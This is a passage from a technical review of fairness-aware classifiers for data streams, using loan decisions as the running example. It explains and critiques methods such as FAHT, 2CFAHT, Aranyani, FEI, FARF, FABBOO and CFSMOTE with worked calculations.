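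Group measures are easy to check because they require only counting, with no auditors and no distance between people. A regulator can compute the cumulative gap from four numbers, which even a lender that keeps no records can supply. Individual measures depend entirely on the distance, and the hard moral questions are hidden in the choice of distance. A distance based on income, for example, allows a lender to refuse women more often wherever women earn less. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge that harmless-looking attributes such as education or postcode can stand in for protected group membership. A distance can also correct for past injustice. Gillen and colleagues suggest that it might leave out attributes that people cannot change, such as race, age and gender. But someone has to decide what to leave out, and an auditor who shares the lender's prejudices will not object to them.

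Neither kind of measure guarantees that anyone gets a loan. Bechavod points out that a constant predictor never violates individual fairness, and a lender that refuses everyone also has a parity gap of zero.

A lender that decides one person at a time and keeps no individual records can still maintain exact parity counts, over the whole stream and over recent cases, with almost no memory. It can promise consistency between individuals only if it groups them into coarse types, decides in batches or rarely changes its rule. That is a good reason to start with parity, but a small parity gap doesn't show that the lender treated the woman it refused in March consistently with similar applicants. Gupta and Kamble argue that an institution is highly exposed to claims of demonstrable discrimination if it can't show fairness in hindsight under some reasonable distance, ideally a public one. A table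 of floors for a few broad types of applicant would at least let a lender answer such a claim, provided it is willing to stay bound by its earliest offers.

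## Fair decision trees that keep counts instead of records

A lender that keeps no records can still compute its parity gap from four running counts, and it can also train a decision tree from counts. Lammers and colleagues note that many fair stream learners are variants of one such tree, the Hoeffding tree, with a modified rule for choosing each split.

### How a Hoeffding tree grows

A decision tree is a series of questions about an applicant, such as whether their salary is above 30,000. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which holds a decision. The tree grows when the learner replaces a leaf with a new question. An ordinary learner chooses the question by going through everyone in the dataset who reached that leaf. In *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (2000), Domingos and Hulten proposed using only as many cases as the choice requires, and used a statistical bound to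 determine that number.

The usual score for a question is its information gain. If a share $q$ of the people at a leaf would repay, the entropy of the leaf is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is 1 when half would repay and 0 when all or none would. Information gain is the leaf's entropy minus the average entropy of its branches, weighted by their size. Suppose 600 applicants have reached a leaf and half of them repay. Splitting them by salary gives two branches of 300, in which 80% and 20% repay. Splitting them by savings gives two branches of 300 with 70% and 30%. The gain is 0.278 for salary and 0.119 for savings.

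Salary's lead of 0.159 could be luck, so Domingos and Hulten compare it with a margin taken from the Hoeffding bound:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases at the leaf, $R$ is the range of the score (1 for information gain with two classes), and $\delta$ is the error probability the user accepts. If $\delta$ is one in ten million, the margin $\epsilon$ is 0.20 after 200 cases and 0.063 after 2,000. The learner splits the leaf once the best question leads the second best by more than $\epsilon$, so a steady lead of 0.159 is enough after 318 cases.

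To compute the gains, the learner needs one count at each leaf for every combination of attribute value and label. With $d$ attributes, up to $v$ values each and $c$ classes, it stores at most $dvc$ counts per leaf, however many people have passed through. Counts at new leaves start at zero. The learner also scores not splitting, and splits only if the best question scores higher. Two equally good questions could delay a split forever, so the learner can choose the one with the higher current score once $\epsilon$ falls below a threshold $\tau$.

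Domingos and Hulten prove that the resulting tree is close to the one a learner with unlimited data would grow. If a fraction $p$ of the cases that reach any level of the tree end there, the expected share of cases that take a different path through the two trees is at most $\delta/p$. With $p$ at 1% and $\delta$ at one in ten million, this bound is 0.001%. The theorem requires that the score be an average over the cases at the leaf, that the population not change, and that the cases come in random order. They advise users to randomize stored data that are in some other order first.

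### FAHT and its fairness gain

FAHT, the fairness-aware Hoeffding tree of Zhang and Ntoutsi, keeps this procedure and changes the score. Write $G(D)$ for the label gap between men and women among the people $D$ at a leaf, and $D_v$ for those who go down branch $v$. The fairness gain of a question $A$ is the reduction in the size of the gap, with each branch weighted by its share of people:

$$FG(D,A) = |G(D)| - \sum_v \frac{|D_v|}{|D|}\,|G(D_v)|$$

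If the gap is 20 points at the leaf and 15 points in every branch, the fairness gain is 0.05. FAHT multiplies this by the information gain $IG$, except when the fairness gain is zero:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} IG\cdot FG & \text{when } FG\neq 0\\ IG & \text{when } FG=0\end{cases}$$

Zhang and Ntoutsi multiplied the two gains rather than adding them because the gains may be on different scales, and one could then dominate the sum.

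The new score requires the learner to keep separate counts for men and women, and separate bell curves for numeric attributes. Zhang and Ntoutsi estimate that each leaf needs memory on the order of $(d+2)vc$ and call the increase negligible. Their estimate looks too low, because the learner needs the group counts for every value of every attribute. With 14 attributes ($d$) of ten values each ($v$) and two classes ($c$), an ordinary leaf has 280 counts and their formula gives 320. Separate counts for men and women come to 560, which still takes up very little space.

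The exception for zero is a bigger problem. Since no gap can shrink by more than 100 points, a question that reduces the gap can never outscore an equally informative one that leaves it unchanged. If two questions each have an information gain of 0.20, one that leaves the gap unchanged scores 0.20, while one that reduces it by 5 points scores 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01. Questions that widen the gap get negative scores, as intended, but if two widen it equally, the less informative one scores higher. If both widen the gap by 5 points, a question with an information gain of 0.10 scores −0.005 and one with 0.20 scores −0.01.

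### A high fairness gain can go with unequal decisions

FAHT also measures the gap where it has little to do with the tree's decisions. Suppose the 600 applicants in the example are 300 men, 60% of whom repay, and 300 women, 40% of whom repay.

| | Salary | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the upper branch | 200 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Women in the upper branch | 100 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Men who repay, upper and lower branch | 80%, 20% | 80%, 40% |
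| Women who repay, upper and lower branch | 80%, 20% | 60%, 20% |
| Information gain | 0.278 | 0.119 |
| Fairness gain | 0.20 | 0 |
| FAHT's score | 0.056 | 0.119 |
| Decision gap if the upper branch gets loans | 33 points | 0 |

Fairness gain compares the labels of men and women within each branch, not how many of each group go there. Splitting by salary has the highest possible fairness gain, because men and women with similar salaries repay equally often. But if the lender accepts the upper branch, it accepts two thirds of the men and one third of the women. Splitting by savings leads to perfect parity, even though it has no fairness gain. Everyone at a leaf normally gets the same decision, so a gap in decisions arises only when men and women reach the leaves in different proportions.

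FAHT makes the fairer choice here only because of the exception for zero. If splitting by savings reduced the label gap by a single point, its score would drop to 0.001 and FAHT would choose salary. One could defend fairness gain as a test of whether an attribute accounts for the difference between the groups, which matters to anyone who considers salary a legitimate reason for refusal. But Zhang and Ntoutsi judge the finished tree by statistical parity, which is a different standard.

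FAHT did reduce the decision gap in their experiments, but it also lost some accuracy. They say the gap shrank because FAHT chooses better questions. On Adult, the ordinary Hoeffding tree starts with capital gains, which they say reflect the advantage of men in the data, whereas FAHT starts with age. Yet in their table of correlations, sex is slightly more correlated with age (−0.09) than with capital gains (−0.05).

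Another likely reason is that FAHT grows smaller trees and makes fewer positive decisions. When Lammers and colleagues ran it on their shuffled streams, it identified only 47.6% of the high earners in Adult and 19.7% of those in Census. In Adult, women received positive decisions at about 22% of the men's rate, compared with 36% in the labels, so the disparity measured as a ratio was worse than in the data.

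### How 2CFAHT weighs fairness against accuracy

Zhang and Zhao designed 2CFAHT, the "customizable and concept-adapting" version, for populations that change. Its score is

$$AFIG(D,A) = IG(D,A)\times e^{\gamma\, UFG(D,A)}$$

where $UFG$ is a new version of the fairness gain and $\gamma$ sets how much fairness counts. With $\gamma = 1$ and an information gain of 0.20, a question scores 0.200 if its fairness gain is zero, 0.210 if it is 0.05 and 0.190 if it is −0.05. This removes the jump at zero, and a more informative question now always scores higher than a less informative one with the same fairness gain.

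With $\gamma = 0$, the score is plain information gain. Zhang and Zhao also tried fixed values from 1 to 10,000 and found, as expected, that lower values gave more accuracy and less fairness. At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, a fairness gain of 0.05 multiplies the score by $e^{500}$, a number with 218 digits, so information gain hardly matters.

The new fairness gain adds up the gaps in the branches without weighting them by size:

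$$UFG(D,A) = |G(D)| - \sum_v |G(D_v)|$$

Zhang and Zhao sum the gaps instead of averaging them so that large gaps in small branches still count, but the sum grows with the number of branches. Suppose a split reduces the gap from 20 points to 5 in every branch. $UFG$ is then 0.10 with two branches, 0 with four and −0.30 with ten, although the gap in each branch is the same in all three cases. Attributes with many values, such as occupation, therefore look harmful. Random variation in small branches makes this worse, because the gaps are absolute values and can't cancel out. The formula contradicts Zhang and Zhao's claim that the measure favours larger reductions regardless of how many values an attribute has.

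Even with two branches, a split that leaves the gap unchanged counts as harmful. In the example, splitting by savings has a $UFG$ of 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. With $\gamma = 1$, savings scores 0.097 and salary scores 0.340, so 2CFAHT would choose salary, which leads to a decision gap of 33 points.

2CFAHT monitors accuracy and fairness at each question in the tree and adjusts $\gamma$ when either deteriorates. A 20% fall in accuracy alone lowers $\gamma$ by 20%, and a 20% fall in fairness alone raises it by 20%. If both fall, $\gamma$ should move to help whichever fell more, but the published formula has two errors in this case. First, the condition $b<c<0$, where $b$ is the relative change in accuracy and $c$ the relative change in fairness, means that accuracy fell more, yet it appears in both the rule for lowering $\gamma$ and the rule for raising it. Second, the size of the adjustment under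 this condition, $(b-c)/c$, can exceed its stated maximum of 1. If accuracy falls by 30% and fairness by 10%, the adjustment is 2. Lowering $\gamma$ by 200% makes it negative, and the score would then favour questions that widen the gap.

The learner also uses the new $\gamma$ to start growing an alternative subtree from the same point. It trains both versions on new applicants. If the alternative is "more accurate or fair", it replaces the old subtree; otherwise, the learner deletes the alternative. A fairer but less accurate subtree can therefore replace the old one, and a more accurate but less fair subtree can later replace that one. The learner needs more memory than FAHT because it keeps counts at every node of the main tree and the alternatives, whereas FAHT keeps them only at the leaves.

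### Whether the Hoeffding guarantee carries over

Zhang and Ntoutsi write that the theoretical guarantees "still hold up" for FAHT, and Zhang and Zhao make the same claim for 2CFAHT. Neither paper proves the claim, and there are good reasons to think it is false.

Even in the ordinary Hoeffding tree, the bound doesn't apply to information gain. It requires a score that is an average of one number per case, but information gain depends on frequencies across the whole leaf, as Rutkowski, Pietruczuk and colleagues pointed out in *Decision trees for mining data streams based on the McDiarmid's bound*. They used McDiarmid's inequality instead, which works for any function of independent cases as long as replacing one case changes the result only a little. For information gain, their margin is far too wide to be useful. With two classes, 2,000 cases and the same $\delta$ as before, the margin is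 about 14, but the gain can't exceed 1. For the Gini index, another measure of how mixed a leaf is, the margin is 0.51 and the largest possible gain is 0.5.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *MIST*, sharpened the Gini result. They proved that replacing one of $n$ cases changes the gain by at most $4/n$, for any number of classes, and that no smaller constant is possible. Their margin is still so wide that the tree never split on a dataset of 26 letters. When they put the ordinary Hoeffding rule back, average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 82.3% to 83.1%. The Hoeffding rule thus seems to be a good rule of thumb, though nobody should take the "one in ten million" literally.

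Fairness gain is a harder case, because it can depend heavily on one person. Suppose a leaf contains thousands of men and one woman. Splitting by salary puts half of the men in each branch, and the woman in the upper one. Of the men, 80% repay in the upper branch and 20% in the lower. If the woman defaults, the fairness gain is 0.10, and if she repays, it is 0.40. Her label alone changes FAHT's score from 0.028 to 0.111, no matter how many men there are. McDiarmid's inequality can't give a margin that shrinks with $n$ here. A proof would at least have to assume a minimum number of people from each group in each branch.

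FAHT's scores are also small compared with the margin. A lead of 0.01 exceeds $\epsilon$ only after about 80,000 cases at a single leaf, which is more people than the Adult dataset contains. The rule for ties therefore has to settle choices that close. With $\tau$ at 0.05, the learner picks whichever question scores highest after 3,224 cases, and the bound does not show whether that question is the right one.

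If someone proved a bound for these scores, it would show only that the tree resembles the one that unlimited data would produce with the same score. That tree could still have a large decision gap, as splitting by salary does in the example. The proof would also need a stable population, but 2CFAHT is meant for changing populations and alters its own score as it runs, so it has no fixed best question to find. Pham and colleagues add that their guarantee covers one split decision at a time. The chance of at least one mistake keeps growing over an endless stream.

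### Aranyani: a tree of fixed size

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Group Fairness in Online Settings Using Oblique Decision Forests*, abandoned split scores altogether. Their method, Aranyani, starts with complete trees and gradually adjusts the questions in them. The trees are oblique, which means that a question can combine all the features, for instance by asking whether income minus twice the debt exceeds some level. They are also soft. Node $j$ at depth $i$ computes

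$$n_{ij}(x) = g(w_{ij}\cdot x + b_{ij})$$

where $w_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are adjustable weights and $g$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A share $n_{ij}$ of the applicant goes left and the rest goes right. Someone who goes 70% left at the first node and 60% left at the next reaches the leftmost leaf of a two-level tree with a share of 42%. The prediction is the average of the values at all the leaves, weighted by these shares.

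The prediction changes smoothly with the weights, so Aranyani can learn by gradient descent. For each weight, it computes the gradient, which shows how a small change would affect the loss, and then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Most of the experiments used three trees of height 4, each with 15 nodes and 16 leaves. The trees never grow, so memory use stays constant.

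A single applicant is enough to compute an error but not a gap between groups. The obvious solution is to store everyone and run them all through the updated model at each step. Aranyani avoids this by applying a fairness constraint at each node:

$$F_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[n_{ij}(x)\mid \text{men}] - \mathbb{E}[n_{ij}(x)\mid \text{women}]$$

This is the difference between the average shares of men and women that go left. Training adds a penalty for this difference, weighted by $\lambda$. To compute the penalty's gradient, the learner needs only the average of each node's output and the average of that output's gradient, kept separately for each group. It updates these averages with each new person and then discards the record. With 14 numeric features, the averages for three trees come to 1,440 numbers.

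Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove a link between the nodes and the final prediction. If the outputs for a man and a woman picked at random differ on average by at most $\epsilon$ at every node, the parity gap of a tree of height $h$ is at most

$$h\,2^h\,\epsilon$$

The bound holds because the share that reaches a leaf is a product of $h$ numbers between 0 and 1, and two such products can't differ by more than the sum of the differences between their factors. The difference is therefore at most $h\epsilon$ per leaf, or $h2^h\epsilon$ across all $2^h$ leaves. At height 4 the bound is $64\epsilon$, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points requires an $\epsilon$ below 0.0008. The bound applies to the gap between average scores before rounding to yes or no. If every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the gap would be 2 points in the scores and 100 points in the decisions.

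The theorem also requires more than Aranyani enforces, because its condition compares individual men with individual women, while training only brings the group averages together. As an extreme example, suppose half of the men have both a degree and a car and the other half have neither, while half of the women have only a degree and the other half have only a car. The first node splits on the degree and both nodes below it split on the car. At every node, half of the men and half of the women go left, so all the constraints are met. But if the lender accepts people with both or neither, it accepts every man and no women. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint is weaker, but they chose it because the stronger version requires pairs of people from opposite groups and would push the tree towards giving everyone the same output.

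### Averages from an earlier tree

Aranyani's running averages include outputs from every version of the tree since the start of the stream. The 10,001st woman's output counts for only 1/10,001 of the average for women, and the other 10,000 outputs came from earlier versions of the tree. Computing the exact average for the current tree would require running all those women through it, which is impossible without their records.

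For independent applicants from one unchanging population, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient of each node's penalty is at most $\delta B/2$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of an applicant's feature vector and $\delta$ is a setting of the penalty, 0.01 in the experiments. This error need not shrink as the stream gets longer, so their convergence theorem guarantees only that the average squared size of the gradients falls to about $2^{2h-2}\lambda^2\delta^2B^2$, which is $64\lambda^2\delta^2B^2$ at height 4. Small gradients mean that training has settled, but the gap may still be large.

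Drift makes old averages much more harmful, because they reflect a change as slowly as the cumulative parity gap does. Suppose a node sends men left 5 percentage points more often than women over the first 10,000 of each, and a change in the population then reverses this difference. Until another 10,000 of each have arrived, the penalty keeps pushing the node to send even fewer men left, which widens the real difference. Averages that gradually give less weight to old cases would shorten the delay, but the error bound would need a new proof. The existing proof assumes that applicants are independent draws from one distribution, which isn't true of a changing population or a sorted stream.

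### Aranyani's experiments and the majority baseline

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested Aranyani on five datasets. Existing models first converted the photographs and comments into lists of numbers.

| Dataset | Cases | What the classifier predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,500 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Men and women |
| Census | 199,500 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Men and women |
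| COMPAS | 7,200 | Whether a defendant will reoffend | Two racial groups |
| CelebA | 202,600 | Blond hair in a photograph | Men and women |
| CivilComments | 33,900 | Whether an online comment is toxic | Comments labelled Muslim or Christian |

Aranyani achieved the best trade-off between accuracy and parity on all five. The constraints at the nodes were important for this. A variant with the same trees but constraints at the leaves stopped becoming fairer beyond a certain point, because the fairness gradients almost vanished at nodes far from the leaves. A small neural network had the same problem.

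On Adult, Aranyani had a similar trade-off to a version that stored every case to compute the gap, and it was about 3 times faster and used about 23% less memory. This is good evidence that the averages are accurate enough when the population is stable. The memory saving is modest, but it would grow in a longer stream because the other version keeps every record.

The most revealing comparison is with a baseline that gives a classifier's answer with probability $p$ and the most common label otherwise. In Adult that label is a low income, so the baseline amounts to refusing people at random, which is no real attempt at fairness and a policy a lender could hardly defend. The mixing multiplies the gap by $p$. At $p = 0.5$, a classifier with 84% accuracy and a gap of 20 points becomes one with 80% accuracy and a gap of 10 points. Hoeffding trees, an adaptive version of them and FAHT often did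 worse than this baseline, which a fair learning method ought to beat easily.

The comparison with FAHT is less direct than the others, because Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues couldn't run its public code and copied the results from the original paper. But the original figures support their conclusion. On Adult and Census, the fairness gain achieved about as much as random refusals would. If one mixes random refusals into Zhang and Ntoutsi's ordinary Hoeffding tree until its gap equals FAHT's, its expected accuracy is 81.7% on Adult, against 81.8% for FAHT, and 94.4% on Census, against 94.3%.

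Aranyani was much slower than a Hoeffding tree, taking 33 minutes rather than 5 to process 32,000 people from Adult. When it learned only from the cases it had predicted as positive in COMPAS, as a lender learns only from the loans it grants, it could no longer reach its highest accuracies. It also did worse when people didn't arrive in random order. In one test on Adult, 90% of the people with the more common label came first, followed by everyone with the other label and then the remaining 10%. Accuracy dropped sharply when the second label appeared and then partly recovered. The test ordered people by label, so it doesn't show what happens when a sensitive group arrives late.

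### Newer trees, from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved fair trees and streaming trees separately. In *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees*, Quintanilla and Van Horebeek (2025) propose a fairness criterion for single nodes and prove how it relates to statistical parity, a link that FAHT lacks. However, they build the criterion into CART, a standard method for growing trees from a fixed dataset, so a streaming version would still have to estimate it from counts.

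Pham and colleagues work with streams but don't consider fairness. Their treatment of new leaves may be their most useful idea for a fair tree. In an ordinary Hoeffding tree, new leaves start with empty counts. In FAHT the counts for men and women are empty too, so a new leaf has no information about the gap between them. In MIST, new leaves inherit estimates from the leaf that was split. Without this inheritance, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.4%. Group counts could be inherited in the same way, but this would be risky under drift. When Pham and colleagues made the data change at the moment of a split, accuracy was 93.5% with the inherited counts at a fifth of their full weight and 86.4% with them at full weight.

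## Changing the training examples or the decision threshold

Each of the fair trees described so far needs its own learning algorithm. A lender can instead change the examples its classifier learns from, or accept women at a lower score than men. These methods often need more than running counts, and some store complete records of thousands of applicants.

### FEI: repairing a thousand applicants at a time

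*Fairness-enhancing interventions in stream classification* (Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi, 2019) adapts two standard repairs for fixed datasets, massaging and reweighting, to streams. Later papers call this method FEI. It collects applicants in chunks of 1,000 and measures the parity gap in the current classifier's decisions on each chunk. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, FEI repairs the chunk before the classifier trains on it.

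Massaging swaps the labels of $M$ women and $M$ men. With the four counts from the parity gap and a chunk of $n$ people,

$$M = \frac{u^+(p^++p^-) - p^+(u^++u^-)}{n}$$

Suppose 180 of 600 men and 40 of 400 women have a positive label, so $M$ is 48. If FEI relabels 48 women as positive and 48 men as negative, 22% of each group has a positive label, and the total is still 220. FEI trains a second classifier on the chunk and relabels the people closest to the decision boundary, since changing their labels should disturb the model least.

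Reweighting leaves the labels alone. Each man with a positive label gets the weight

$$\frac{600 \times 220}{1{,}000 \times 180} = 0.73$$

and each woman with a positive label gets 2.2 by the same formula. The weighted share of positive labels is again 22% in both groups.

FEI computes $M$ from the classifier's decisions but applies the swaps to the labels, so massaging may not remove the gap in the labels. If the decision gap in the example were 5 points instead of 20, FEI would make only 12 swaps, leaving 28% of the men and 13% of the women with a positive label.

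On the Adult dataset, processed in file order, the best result came from a classifier that compares each person with the ten most similar people in the previous chunk. Massaging cut its parity gap from 19 points to 4 and lowered its accuracy by about one point. Reweighting did worse overall and couldn't help this classifier, which ignores weights. Massaging also reduced the gap more than leaving sex out of the features did. Iosifidis and colleagues tried discarding the classifier and training a new one whenever they found a gap, but this worked less well than updating the old one, probably because it discarded too much of what the old one had learned.

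FEI has to hold 1,000 complete records at a time, which for the Adult dataset is 15,000 values, including the labels. The lender can still decide on each applicant immediately, but with a classifier that may be almost 1,000 applicants out of date.

Repaired labels also don't guarantee fair decisions. In their 2021 paper, Iosifidis and colleagues tested massaging on shuffled Adult data with a different classifier, and the cumulative parity gap was 23.7 points, compared with 17.8 for boosting with no fairness correction. They attribute massaging's gap to small gaps adding up across chunks. That can't be the whole explanation, because every chunk in a shuffled stream resembles the last, so a repair that worked within chunks would also have closed the total gap.

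### FARF: giving successful men less weight

Zhang and colleagues designed FARF, a random forest, to learn in one pass. It imitates the random samples that trees in an ordinary forest train on by drawing a random number $K$ for each applicant and training as if that person had appeared $K$ times. $K$ follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 6, so it is zero only about once in 400 draws.

For the imitation to work, each tree needs its own draw. The published pseudocode draws the weight once per applicant, before the loop over the trees. As printed, then, every tree gets the same weights, and the trees differ only because each considers a random subset of features when it splits. (They choose splits with FAHT's score, but use the unweighted fairness gain from 2CFAHT.)

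To reduce the parity gap, FARF gives less weight to men with positive labels. Earlier methods gave more weight to women with positive labels, but Zhang and colleagues argue that these women are too rare for the extra weight to have much effect and may not appear in the stream for long periods. Repeating the same few examples also makes the trees learn rules that fit only those women.

With $G_t$ as the cumulative parity gap, the weight is

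$$\text{fair}K = \begin{cases} G_t K & \text{for men with a positive label, if } G_t>0\\ K & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule works backwards. The table applies it to Adult, where 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have a positive label.

| Cumulative gap | Weight left to men with a positive label | Men who appear to have a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 50% | 17.9% |
| 28 points | 28% | 10.9% |
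| 10 points | 10% | 4.2% |
| 1 point | 1% | 0.4% |
| Zero or below | 100% | 30.4% |

The correction is strongest when the gap has almost closed, and it stops abruptly when the gap closes. A weight of 28% would make men and women look equally successful. At any smaller positive gap, men look less successful than women, so the trees learn to refuse more men until the cumulative gap reaches zero and the men's full weight returns.

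FARF therefore behaves much like a switch. Turning the correction on and off can keep the cumulative gap near zero, which may help explain why FARF finished the race-sorted Census stream with a gap of only 0.07 points. But applicants who arrive while the correction is on may face a very different classifier from those who arrive while it is off, and late in a stream the cumulative gap moves so slowly that each phase could last for thousands of people. Multiplying by $1-G_t$ instead would remove the jump, but the correction would then be weak, since at a gap of 20 points 25.9% of men would still appear to have a positive label.

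FARF also has a version that gives men with positive labels a fixed weight, $\alpha K$. Zhang and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.5 and found that accuracy and the parity gap both rose with $\alpha$. At 0.3, 11.6% of men in Adult appear to have a positive label, close to the women's rate. This version's behavior is much easier to predict, but the lender has to choose $\alpha$ in advance, and the correction continues even if the gap closes or reverses.

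Each tree has ADWIN detectors for accuracy and fairness. When either detects a change, FARF starts a standby tree, which trains on new applicants but doesn't vote. The standby tree replaces the old tree if its parity gap is smaller. According to the pseudocode, FARF compares the two trees only when ADWIN signals another change in the old tree, so a better standby tree may go unused indefinitely.

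FARF also gives fairer trees more weight in the vote. By default, the replacement and voting rules both use fairness alone, although users can switch both to accuracy instead. The default is risky because a tree that rejects everyone has a parity gap of zero, so it would replace any tree with a gap and get the largest possible weight in the vote. A young tree trained on few positive labels is quite likely to reject everyone, especially on Census, where 94% of labels are negative.

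### FABBOO: a separate threshold for women

Iosifidis and colleagues adjust the decision itself. Their method, FABBOO, uses boosting, in which a series of trees learns from each applicant and later trees concentrate on people whom earlier ones got wrong. With the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$ and $h_i(x)$ as the prediction of tree $i$, the weight passed to the next tree is

$$w_{i+1} = \min\{(1-\gamma)^{q_i/2},\,1\}, \qquad q_i = q_{i-1} + y\,h_i(x) - \frac{\gamma}{2+\gamma}$$

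where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1, and $q_0$ is 0. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, an applicant whom the first 19 trees all classify correctly reaches the twentieth with a weight of 0.39. If they all get the applicant wrong, the weight stays at 1.

FABBOO then adjusts these weights for class imbalance. Let $O$ be the share of positive labels minus the share of negative labels. FABBOO divides the weight by $1+O$ for people with a positive label and by $1-O$ for people with a negative label. In Census, $O$ is −0.876, so each positive example would count 8.1 times and each negative one 0.53 times, which would give both classes the same total weight.

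FABBOO estimates the shares with a running average that multiplies the old value by $\lambda$ and gives the newest label a weight of $1-\lambda$. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the last seven people make up more than half of the average. Since only one person in 16 has a positive label in Census, the estimate fluctuates. This setting also limits the correction, because a new positive label raises the estimated share of positives to at least 10%, which caps the multiplier at 5. Iosifidis and colleagues recommend values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.9. Lower values made the weights erratic, and higher values made them slow to respond when the rare class changed.

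For fairness, FABBOO counts how many more women it should have accepted so far to match the men's rate:

$$n_t = \text{women}\times\frac{\text{accepted men}}{\text{men}} - \text{accepted women}$$

If the classifier has accepted 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, $n_t$ is 100. FABBOO keeps a window of up to 2,000 recent women with positive labels. It ranks those the classifier wrongly refused by score and uses the hundredth-highest score as the new threshold for women. If that score is 0.38, women need 0.38 while men still need 0.50. A second version equalizes opportunity by counting only people with positive labels.

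FABBOO reacts more strongly to the same gap as the stream gets longer, because $n_t$ covers the whole stream while the window has a fixed size. A gap of one percentage point means 10 missing acceptances after 1,000 women and 1,000 after 100,000, so FABBOO would move much further down its list in the second case. The method also sets the threshold using women who were refused but would have repaid, and a real lender never finds out who they are.

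On shuffled Adult data, FABBOO reduced the cumulative parity gap to 0.2 points. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high earners and on low earners, was 76.3%. Without the correction for class imbalance, it identified 59.7% of high earners instead of 70.6%. A version that measured the gap only over chunks of 1,000 people accepted 98.7% of high earners but also about three quarters of low earners, and its gap was still 17 points.

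FABBOO assumes that the protected group never changes, so it would not lower the threshold for men if women started to do better. *Discrimination and Class Imbalance Aware Online Naïve Bayes* (Badar, Fisichella and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that can correct a gap in either direction. It stores no records, because naive Bayes computes the odds of a positive label by multiplying one factor for each feature, and it can calculate these factors from running counts, means and variances. When women receive too few positive decisions, the method moves 0.1% of the count of women with negative labels to the count with positive labels, and does the opposite for men. It repeats this after each applicant until the gap is within the tolerance. If the gap lasted for 1,000 applicants, the method would have moved about 63% of the original count of women with negative labels.

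The shift is meant to change the factor for sex and leave the other features alone, so it amounts to a separate threshold for each sex. On shuffled Adult data, ordinary naive Bayes had a parity gap of 38.9 points and a balanced accuracy of 79.4%. With this correction and an adjustment for class imbalance, the gap fell to 0.05 points and balanced accuracy to 78.6%. When the shift was 0.1% per applicant, the gap settled at a low value after about 20,000 applicants, but at 0.01% it was still falling at the end of the stream.

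### Fair Sampling over Stream: inventing similar people

A common way to handle a rare class is to add synthetic cases to the training data. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, picks a real case and one of its nearest neighbours of the same class, and places a new case at a random point on the line between them. Given one applicant with an income of 30,000 and savings of 4,000, and another with an income of 36,000 and savings of 10,000, it might create a third with an income of 33,000 and savings of 7,000. C-SMOTE does this for streams, using a window of stored cases.

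Balancing the classes this way can make the groups less equal if most of the rare class belongs to the favoured group. In the bank customer data used in *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (Wang, Saxena and colleagues, 2023), random copying added 11,788 customers with a positive label, but only 15% of them came from the disadvantaged group.

Fair Sampling over Stream stores every case since ADWIN last detected drift. It groups similar cases into clusters and drops the 20% that fit their clusters worst, because new cases created at the edge of a cluster would blur its boundary. It then runs SMOTE within each cluster to create synthetic cases. A cluster with 30% of the rare class gets 30% of the synthetic cases. The method counts the real and synthetic cases in each of the four combinations of group and label, and keeps adding cases until both the class balance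 and the parity gap reach their targets.

The method would be hard to rebuild from this description. The formula for allocating invented cases uses the class but not the group, so fairness enters mainly through the stopping rule. As printed, that rule adds cases while the parity gap is below its target. This makes sense only if the gap is the disadvantaged group's rate minus the favoured group's, the reverse of the usual order. Wang and colleagues also give k-nearest neighbours as their clustering algorithm, although it is normally a classification method.

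The same paper introduces Fairness Bonded Utility, a way of judging fairness and performance together. Its line of comparison, like the majority baseline in the Aranyani experiments, comes from replacing 10% to 100% of an uncorrected classifier's decisions with one constant decision.

In the earlier example, replacing half of the decisions with refusals lowered the classifier's accuracy from 84% to 80% and its gap from 20 points to 10. A fair method that also has a 10-point gap is a "good" trade-off if its accuracy is 82% and a "poor" one if its accuracy is 78%. A method that improves both performance and fairness is "win-win", one that worsens both is "lose-lose", and one that improves performance but worsens fairness is "inverted".

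Wang and colleagues rated 79% of Fair Sampling over Stream's results as good or win-win, compared with 58% for FABBOO, 32% for FAHT and 31% for C-SMOTE. These percentages count a tiny improvement the same as a large one. They also depend on whether the baseline accepts or refuses everyone. One of the performance measures was recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. Accepting everyone gives perfect recall with no gap between groups, so no method could beat that baseline, while refusing everyone gives zero recall and is easy to beat.

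The figures are also difficult to compare with those in other papers. Wang and colleagues found that FAHT had a recall of 28% on a set of 311,367 New York police records. In the FABBOO paper, FAHT's recall was 0.4% on a dataset of the same name and size.

### CFSMOTE: four windows and a flip test

Lammers and colleagues' method, CFSMOTE, directly balances the four combinations of sex and label. It keeps a window of real cases for each combination. If any combination makes up less than 24.5% of all cases, real and synthetic, CFSMOTE generates more from neighbours in the same window. ADWIN monitors the shares of labels and sexes, and when it detects a change, CFSMOTE drops old cases. Because CFSMOTE treats all four subgroups alike, users don't have to specify whether men or women are at a disadvantage.

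In Adult, high-earning women make up about 3.6% of the people and low-earning men 46.5%. To bring every subgroup to 24.5%, CFSMOTE has to add about 75 synthetic people for every 100 real ones. In the resulting data, 11 out of 12 high-earning women are synthetic, so the classifier learns about this subgroup mostly from interpolation between a small number of real women.

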